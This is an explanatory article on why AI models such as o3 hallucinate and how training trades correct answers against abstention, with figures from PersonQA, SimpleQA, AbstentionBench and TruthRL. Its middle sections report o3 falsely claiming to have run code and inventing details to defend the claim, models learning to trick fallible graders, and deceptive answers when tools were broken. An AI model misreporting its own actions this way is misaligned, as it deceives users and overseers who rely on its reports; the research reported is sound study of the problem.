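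For every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Whether that was an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, o3 outscores o1 only when the penalty is below 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7.

o3 may have been further along the same risk-coverage curve as o1, so the rise in risk from 25% to 36% doesn't prove that it was worse at judging what it knew. The system card gives only one point for each model, which isn't enough to compare their curves. One way to check would be to tell o1 to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and see whether its results then resemble o3's.

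OpenAI calls the effect "minor" on SimpleQA, where o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. o1 already answered 91% of the questions, which left less room for a difference. But a smaller share of o3's extra answers were right than on PersonQA. Per hundred questions, o3 got two more right and seven more wrong, so if a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.3 points.

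Answering more often can't fully explain o4-mini's hallucinations. On PersonQA, it answered 21 more questions per hundred than o1 but got 11 fewer right. Attempting more questions doesn't reduce the number of correct answers, so o4-mini must also have had less knowledge, at least about the people in this test. OpenAI had expected this, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more.

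### The baseline moved

The comparison would have looked different with o1's original scores. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gave o1 an accuracy of 55% on PersonQA and a hallucination rate of 20%, so it answered 75% of the questions. Compared with that version, o3 answered 17 more questions per hundred, 4 of them correctly and 13 incorrectly. The increase in errors is smaller than in the April comparison, but the increase in correct answers is much smaller too. The later card's only explanation is a general note that comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch, but o1's accuracy fell by eight points, which is more than a slight change.

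o4-mini's figures moved too. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) listed it at 35.6% right and 36.1% wrong on PersonQA. Its accuracy was the same as in April, but it now gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred. A new version of the model, different instructions or a different grader could each have produced that change. Whatever the reason, two sets of results for a model of the same name differed by 12 points, which makes it hard to read much into the exact size of the 17-point gap between o1 and o3.

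The 2024 card also includes results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without reasoning training. It got 50% right and 30% wrong on PersonQA. That is a risk of 37.5%, slightly above o3's, so o3's answers were about as reliable as GPT-4o's. o1 was the unusual model, since it abstained more than GPT-4o and made fewer errors when it did answer.

### Three explanations and their evidence

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The answer rates support this explanation, but it leaves open why o3 attempted questions that o1 declined. OpenAI presumably wanted more research on that question.

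Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a different kind of hallucination in a pre-release version of o3, which often claimed to have run code even though it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged the claim, the model made up further details to defend it. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce's researchers questioned the model both themselves and with automated agents. They also found such claims in earlier o-series models, and more often than in GPT models.

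Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, hypothesized that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series amplifies problems that standard post-training reduces but doesn't fully remove, TechSpot reported. The difference between o-series and GPT models fits this hypothesis. So does OpenAI's explanation in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

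The PersonQA figures fit the hypothesis less well. o1 also went through large-scale reinforcement learning, yet it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on PersonQA (20% versus 30%) and SimpleQA (44% versus 61%). o3-mini, another reasoning model, gave wrong answers to 14.8% of PersonQA questions, according to TechSpot, though possibly only because it seldom answered. If reinforcement learning made o3 guess more, the amount of reinforcement learning, the tasks used or the later training must also have mattered.

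Training with tools may also have contributed. OpenAI trained o3 to search the web and run code during its chain of thought, then tested it on PersonQA without web search. A model that has learned to look facts up may not have learned to abstain when it can't. The GPT-5 card has some evidence of this kind. When OpenAI gave o3 browsing tasks and deliberately broke the browsing tool, 61% of its responses were deceptive, and the card describes earlier models inventing information in this situation. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, speculates that o3 invents actions because training may sometimes have rewarded fake tool calls as if they had succeeded.

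Transluce suggested another explanation, which applies only to the invented actions. OpenAI's reasoning models don't keep the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation, and the instructions for the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained with similar techniques to o3, tell developers to delete it. When a user asks such a model how it reached its previous answer, it no longer has that reasoning, so it can either say so or make up a plausible method. This could explain some of the false claims about running code, but not the errors on PersonQA, where the questions are about people rather than the model's earlier reasoning.

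Signs that a model was aware of making things up also appeared before o3. In 2024, OpenAI used a second model to search about 100,000 responses from an early version of o1 for deception. The second model flagged 43 responses (0.04%) in which o1 made something up and its chain of thought suggested it was aware of doing so. Most of these came from requests for references that o1 couldn't check without a search engine.

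None of this evidence isolates a cause, because o1 and o3 differ in many ways. They may have different pretraining data, sizes, reinforcement-learning tasks and later training, and OpenAI has published little about any of them. Any of these could change how much factual information a model has learned or how readily it answers. A proper test would change one part of a single model's training and measure the answer rate and accuracy before and after, as some researchers have since done with smaller models.

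### Where GPT-5's improvement came from

GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and its system card treats as o3's successor, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It made far fewer factual errors than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce an error rate as high as o3's. The improvement could have come from more abstention, more factual knowledge or better search. The system card doesn't separate these explanations, and its section on hallucinations has no PersonQA scores, but its other results allow a partial answer.

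On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave fewer wrong answers than o3, mostly because it abstained more. It got 55% right, got 40% wrong and abstained on about 5%. o3 answered essentially every question, getting 54% right and 46% wrong (its accuracy had risen by five points since April). Abstentions therefore account for about five points of the six-point fall in wrong answers, and higher accuracy accounts for the other point. Risk, the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, fell only from 46% to 42%.

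The difference was much larger on open-ended requests. OpenAI used prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and further runs of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each true, false or unsure. OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate here per claim, not per question, as the share of claims with errors.

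| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3, browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The most likely reason gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate than o3 is that it was more selective about what it asserted. A model writing a biography can leave out an uncertain date, for example, which is a small form of abstention. Better searching can't explain the gap, because gpt-5-thinking had less than a fifth of o3's error rate even when neither could browse. Greater knowledge doesn't explain it well either, because the two models were only one point apart in accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-4o was ten points below o3 on that test, yet its error rates on the open-ended prompts were about as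 low as those of gpt-5-thinking. The card doesn't report how many claims each model made, so it doesn't show how much detail gpt-5-thinking left out.

OpenAI also graded responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. Claims by gpt-5-thinking contained errors 65% less often than claims by o3, and its responses contained at least one major error 78% less often. The grader was a language model with web access, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the human checkers did.

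Searching the web helps a great deal when the answer is online. OpenAI reports that o3 with browsing answered 96.6% of PersonQA questions correctly and 2.4% incorrectly. It answered more questions than it did without browsing and made about a fourteenth as many errors. The benefit disappears when a model has no internet access. In tests that Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for AI ran for *Nature*, GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, although it fabricated or muddled only half as many as GPT-4o. Human Progress reprints the passage in *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

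One change in training is directly relevant to the behavior that Transluce found. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete, such as coding without the necessary network access, searching with a broken tool or describing a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI then tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks. When images were missing, 87% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. The rate fell from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools and from 47% to 17% on coding tasks. Because the tests closely resemble the training, they are better evidence that a developer can train away this behavior than that the model became more honest in general.

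The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a test that other researchers designed around questions that are unanswerable, ill-posed or missing necessary information. Of the questions where a model should abstain, o3 abstained on 44% and gpt-5-thinking on 53%.

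## Does training models to reason make them guess more?

Training a model to reason gives it little incentive to abstain. Developers need questions whose answers a program can check, so they mostly use math and coding problems with known solutions. A right answer earns a reward, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, just as on the right-or-wrong tests that favor guessing. The size of the effect on a model's behavior is harder to establish, because the models in the main studies learned to reason in different ways, and many of the tests use only questions that have no answer.

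### How the reward works against abstaining

In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model responds to each question several times. Responses that earn more than the group's average reward become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, and a model responds to a math problem with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and every other response is 0.25 below. These differences add up to +0.75 for the five answers and -0.75 for the three abstentions, which makes the model more likely to answer next time. If none of the eight responses is right, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This reward therefore never makes abstaining more likely, and makes it less likely whenever another response in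 the group is right.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the general rule that on each question, the training update favors either answering or abstaining, whichever earns more reward on average, as long as the model still produces both. When abstaining earns nothing, the update favors answering on every question the model has some chance of getting right.

Training a model on one question also changes how it responds to others. In one experiment, two small models judged whether programs were correct, and a very large reward for finding bugs led them to call about half of the correct programs buggy. In the same way, a model that gets into the habit of answering on solvable problems could carry that habit over to problems with no solution.

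### Questions that have no answer

Most studies that compare abstention before and after reasoning training use unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. A model can notice the missing weight by reading carefully, even if it knows few facts. o3's extra wrong answers on PersonQA were on a different kind of question, like the year in which a little-known scientist won an award. Such a question has an answer, and the model has to judge whether it remembers it.

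The best-known example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises and answers that nobody knows yet, and tested 20 models. They define abstention broadly, so asking for the dog's weight or correcting a false premise counts as well as "I don't know". Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model does abstain. Four of their comparisons show a model before and after it learned to reason or went through reinforcement learning:

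| Before → after | Method | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Imitation | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | Imitation | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B, last stage | Reinforcement learning | 67% → 66% | 79% → 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, last stage | Reinforcement learning | 53% → 51% | 74% → 75% |

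The headline result, that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, refers to percentage points and averages the falls of 20 and 28 in the first two rows. But those two models learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, rather than through reinforcement learning. They may have learned from the stronger model to always reach an answer, or the worked examples may have contained few abstentions. In the Tülu models, where Kirichenko and colleagues could isolate reinforcement learning, it reduced abstention by only one or two points. This is also a weak test, because that stage of training hardly changed accuracy.

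Some of the lost abstention is easy to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in needless abstentions. Kirichenko's team doubts that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty, but the models must already have had some unused ability to recognize these questions.

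Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested reinforcement learning more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Before training, the models abstained at most about 20% of the time on average across three sets of unanswerable questions, and after training they almost never did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate, for example, fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of flawed math word problems.

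Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by, for instance, deleting a key number. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these. Here are the results after ordinary training and after training on the mixture:

| Ordinary → mixed training | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, altered competition problems | Abstention, SelfAware | Average accuracy, five math tests |
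|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

This is the clearest evidence that the choice of training questions matters, because little else differed between the two runs. In three of the four models, making a tenth of the problems unanswerable was enough to raise abstention from almost never to frequent, while accuracy fell by two or three points. The smallest model needed a 30% share. Accuracy fell further when half of the training problems were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45%, compared with 55% when none were, and Llama averaged 25% instead of 36%.

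Shi and colleagues take the high SelfAware scores as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the models may only have learned to abstain on anything other than an ordinary math problem. Every factual question the researchers used, such as where all aliens are located, was unanswerable, and every answerable question was about math, so a model that abstained this way would also score close to 100%. Some of the training examples may also have taught the models the wrong behavior, since a manual check judged only 87% of o3-mini's alterations to be correct.

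In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also improved abstention through reinforcement learning itself. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying the missing information.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

When a reasoning model answers an unanswerable question, its chain of thought often includes doubts about whether the question can be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers, which were often definite.

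Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this gap in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the altered competition problems from Shi and colleagues. Even though the prompt invited them to say "I don't know", the models correctly abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Some failures were invented answers, including one in which a model added a $9.99 shipping charge that wasn't in the problem. In other failures, the model kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word), so a failure to abstain on this test isn't always a guess.

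Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it abstained correctly at one of these interruptions. The share was smaller for cases where the model had invented an answer. The models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable, but asking for an explanation revealed that it was. To avoid this weakness, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy in telling answerable from unanswerable problems was usually above 80%.

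This suggests that the models often detect the flaw but don't act on it. One method monitors the internal signal and encourages the model to abstain when the signal appears. It raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models with people and, for six model families, with ordinary versions of the models. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions as a group were better at abstaining. The researchers attribute this difference to training for reasoning. Part of it could instead come from the reasoning models giving better answers to the solvable problems, since the statistical test concerns the gap between the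 abstaining and answering scores. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the final analysis, but the people had an easier task because they only had to press a button to say whether a question was answerable.

People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning tended to be longer on the unanswerable ones, even though they needed at most about the first quarter of it to notice that something was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that discourages a model from carrying on after that point:

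reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. When k is 10, a model that abstains after 40 sentences gets 0.625. It gets about 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, and only 0.125 if it guesses after 40.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of about 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. However, a reward for correct responses with no bonus for brevity also increased abstention, and it lowered accuracy by only 2 points. With both rewards, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on them counted as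 correct. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the choice of questions, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. The clearest benefit of the new reward is that it reduces computation. A cruder penalty on length reduced computation further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

### Questions whose answers the model may not know

The evidence is weaker for ordinary factual questions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They found that the result depended on the training recipe:

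- **Imitation followed by reinforcement learning.** All four models improved on both tests. DeepSeek-R1 got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.
- **Reinforcement learning alone.** Accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. The largest drop was on TriviaQA, from 45.4% to 15.5%, for a model with 7 billion parameters.
- **Imitation alone.** Average accuracy over the two tests fell in all five models, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

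Yao and colleagues conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it. But they measured accuracy and did not count abstentions separately. A model can give more correct answers and also more wrong ones, as o3 did on PersonQA, and a lower score can come from wrong answers, abstentions or no answer at all. In one model trained only by reinforcement learning, nearly 18% of the failures on SimpleQA involved repeating the same flawed line of thought, sometimes until the model ran out of space. The researchers also compared finished models from several developers rather than training their own, so the recipes differ in more than the order of training.

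Their calibration results are more relevant to guessing, because a model that misjudges its chance of being right can't apply a confidence threshold well. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that agreed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model trained with the full recipe. It widened by 0.042 in a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and by 0.015 and 0.073 in two models trained by imitation.

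The paper also reports that classifiers using the models' internal states could no longer predict whether an answer would be right. This result looks like a mistake. Nine of the ten classifier accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, and one of them is 15.5%, far below the 50% that random guessing would get on a yes-or-no prediction.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests a case between the two kinds of question. It asks about terms and events invented by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". No answer exists, but the wording doesn't reveal this, so a model has to recognize that the name is unfamiliar. Reasoning models were often no better at abstaining on these questions than smaller general-purpose models.

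### Training versus thinking time

A user can often choose how long a reasoning model thinks without retraining it. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made the model more accurate on solvable math and science problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed level or got worse. The distilled DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern on two of the four problem sets.

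OpenAI's o1 did not consistently guess more when its reasoning effort was raised. On science questions with the context removed, its abstention recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of math problems, its recall changed by no more than three percentage points.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tests 14 reasoning models on answerable factual questions. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure. Thinking longer rarely made them much more accurate, but it often changed how many questions they answered. On SimpleQA, the wrong-answer rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters.

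Of the SimpleQA hallucinations that Grok-3 mini avoided at higher reasoning effort, 93.1% became abstentions and 6.9% became correct answers. Of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations at higher effort, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at lower effort. More reasoning made Grok-3 mini abstain more and gpt-oss-20b answer more, but it didn't mainly change what either model could recall. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher effort setting will make a model hallucinate less or more on factual questions.

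The study doesn't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, but it suggests that gpt-oss-20b may have guessed more at high effort because of what the researchers call confirmation bias. At low effort, the model considered a few possible years for an award and then abstained. At high effort, it went from suggesting "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, citing a website and a CV it couldn't consult.

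They add that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so 17% of it was probably more tokens than 46% of the low-effort reasoning. The percentage was probably lower because the model kept reasoning for longer after reaching the wrong answer, not because it reached that answer sooner.

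### Do the results carry over to large models?

The incentive to guess should carry over to current commercial models, because the reward is calculated the same way for a model of any size. But the large drops in abstention are a poor guide to those models, because they were measured in open models with at most 70 billion parameters that had either learned by imitation or trained only on solvable math problems. Commercial developers can also add other rewards, as OpenAI did when it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete a task.

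Several large or commercial reasoning models abstain readily. o1's recall on AbstentionBench was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. On *KGHaluBench*, which asks about real people, places and things, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. gpt-oss-20b declined 56%, although it answered much more often on SimpleQA when it thought for longer. In the test-time study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained more than 80% of the time when told to answer only if sure, so the researchers had to drop that instruction for those two models.

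The effect of thinking time also looks small in newer models, at least on one test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against an artificial world whose facts the testers control. GPT-5.5 hallucinated at a rate of 4.8% both with reasoning switched off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%, while its rate on questions testing uncertainty stayed close to 1%. HalluWorld's questions don't depend on remembered facts, so the result is weak evidence about guessing on tests like SimpleQA.

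Studies differ on whether larger models abstain more. Liu and colleagues found that the larger models in each family they tested did. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on abstention in Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is still debated whether models that have had the full training recipe hallucinate more. A direct test would compare a large model just before and just after its reasoning training, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Developers of commercial models seldom release the earlier version. Among the models in these studies, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come closest to such a pair, but Yao and colleagues reported only the share of right answers for them.

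## How many correct answers are lost when a model is trained to abstain?

A model trained to abstain loses some correct answers. The number depends on how developers teach it to abstain, and the loss can look larger or smaller depending on the model they compare it with. In one study, a model with 8 billion parameters gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than a version trained only for accuracy. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the differences were about 10 and 58. When another team used the same reward with different training data, the loss was more than 20 correct answers per hundred.

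### Learning from "I don't know" labels

The first methods, from 2023 and 2024, used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Researchers asked the model a set of questions, made "I don't know" the target response for those it got wrong, and fine-tuned it on the resulting examples.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once to find the ones it missed. Their main version keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model still answers everything. A variant replaces the answers the model missed with phrases such as "It is not known". They tested LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as a person's citizenship. The variant answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. That is 38% of all questions, compared with 66.5% after ordinary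 fine-tuning on the correct answers. Wrong answers fell from 33.5% to 5.7%, so the variant lost about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. This is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least as much as giving a correct one.

In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues put 8,000 trivia questions to Llama-2-Chat 13B ten times each. In their most cautious method, they trained the model on its own responses, replacing each wrong one with an apology for not being able to answer. A question it got right nine times out of ten therefore appeared in the training data with nine answers and one abstention. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.7% to 68.9%, and the model declined 15.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The drop in accuracy was smaller partly because responses that expressed doubt but contained the right answer still counted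 as correct. On a set of questions from Google searches, the model declined 24.4% of those it had previously got right.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a much stricter standard, labelling a question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right. A question with nine right answers out of ten became an "I don't know" example. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat got 28.6% of the test questions right, compared with 37.4% when the researchers simply told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Only 6% of the fine-tuned model's responses were wrong answers. But it also declined more than two fifths of the questions that met the strict standard for being known, or 19.2% of all the test questions.

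Cheng and colleagues recovered the lost answers by training the model further on pairs of responses. The model learned to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" on questions it knew, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions it didn't. Correct answers rose to 39.3%, but the share of questions that the model rightly declined fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

### Why old labels cause over-abstention

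The labels record what one checkpoint, or saved version of the model, could answer before training, and they stay the same as the model changes. Suppose the checkpoint gets 40 of 100 questions right, so the developer labels the other 60 "I don't know". If the model becomes able to answer ten of those 60 during training, supervised fine-tuning still trains it to decline them, discouraging right answers just as it discourages wrong ones.

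The *R-Tuning* results fit this explanation. LLaMA-13B answered 41.5% of the ParaRel questions correctly before fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The version trained to abstain answered only 44% of the questions, close to the share the original checkpoint got right. Ordinary fine-tuning may have taught the model the expected format and the most common answers more than new facts, but in either case the labels did not reflect the improvement.

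Labels from a different model are an extreme case of the same mismatch. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on labels made for Mistral 7B, its correct answers fell from 28.6% to 18.4%. With labels made for Baichuan2 7B, they fell to 8.9%. Both label sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

### A separate reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the current model has just produced, so it doesn't need fixed labels. The usual binary reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead uses a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

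The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a group has two responses to the same question, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both earn −1. Both equal the average, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5, so the abstention is half a point above average and becomes more likely next time.

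The three-way reward can also discourage abstaining. The group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group's size. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% answering threshold that follows from an error penalty of 1. In the earlier example of two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the three-way reward makes abstaining slightly more likely, whereas the binary reward made it less likely.

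Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the averages when the models had no documents to consult:

| | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
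| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The R-Tuning and TruthRL versions of Llama abstained about equally often, but TruthRL got 11 more questions right per hundred and 13 fewer wrong. When the R-Tuning version did answer, it was wrong 63% of the time, about the same as the prompted model (62%). Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, with no abstention, also made Llama's answers worse, leaving 24.8% right and 75.2% wrong, so the "I don't know" labels were not the only cause of R-Tuning's poor results.

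Two further tests, with retrieved documents, suggest that training works better when the feedback is up to date. In one, Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to the three-way reward, so that abstaining earned +1 on questions that an earlier checkpoint had failed in all 256 attempts. Llama's wrong answers stayed at about 19%, but its correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%. The other test trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With one fixed set of pairs, the model got 41.0% right and 51.1% wrong. After three rounds, with fresh pairs in each, it got 44.3% right and 31.7% wrong, although a fourth round undid most of the improvement.

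### Choosing the right comparison

TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points compared with the prompted model. This understates the loss from abstention, because reinforcement learning also improved the model's answers, as the gain from the binary reward shows. A fairer comparison is with the twin trained on the binary reward, which had the same starting model, questions and algorithm. Compared with that twin, accuracy was 5.7 points lower for Llama, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers, and 10.0 points lower for Qwen, a loss of about a third.

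In return, Llama gave 42.8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and Qwen 57.7 fewer. Llama avoided about seven errors for each correct answer lost, and Qwen about six. If a correct answer earns one point, TruthRL scores higher than its twin when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.13 points for Llama or 0.17 for Qwen.

The binary twin is a fair standard even though it answers almost everything and some of its extra correct answers are lucky guesses. A user would still have received those answers, and the error penalty already accounts for the wrong ones that came with them.

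The models lost the largest share of their correct answers on MuSiQue, the hardest test, whose questions require combining several facts. When trained with a binary reward, Llama answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly and Qwen 13.2%. With TruthRL, these figures fell to 8.2% and 3.6%. A 50% confidence threshold is bound to remove many correct answers when few questions reach it. Yet both TruthRL models still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, they would have scored higher by declining every question.

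With retrieved documents, TruthRL still answered fewer questions correctly than the binary twin, by 7.8 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen, although Llama was 6.7 points more accurate than with prompting alone. Wei and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with prompting alone, its accuracy stayed at about 51% while wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. They did not compare it with a binary twin, so it is unknown how many correct answers it lost relative to one.

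### How much should abstaining earn?

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, then a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. Answering pays when

p > (1 + a)/2

The binary reward is the special case in which a is −1 and the threshold is zero. Wei and colleagues tried three other values with Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

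| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first two increases, from −1 to 0, removed only 3.7 points of correct answers and 20.1 points of wrong ones. The increase from 0 to 0.5 removed another 6.1 points of correct answers but only 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers withheld in that last step would have been right, as expected when the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

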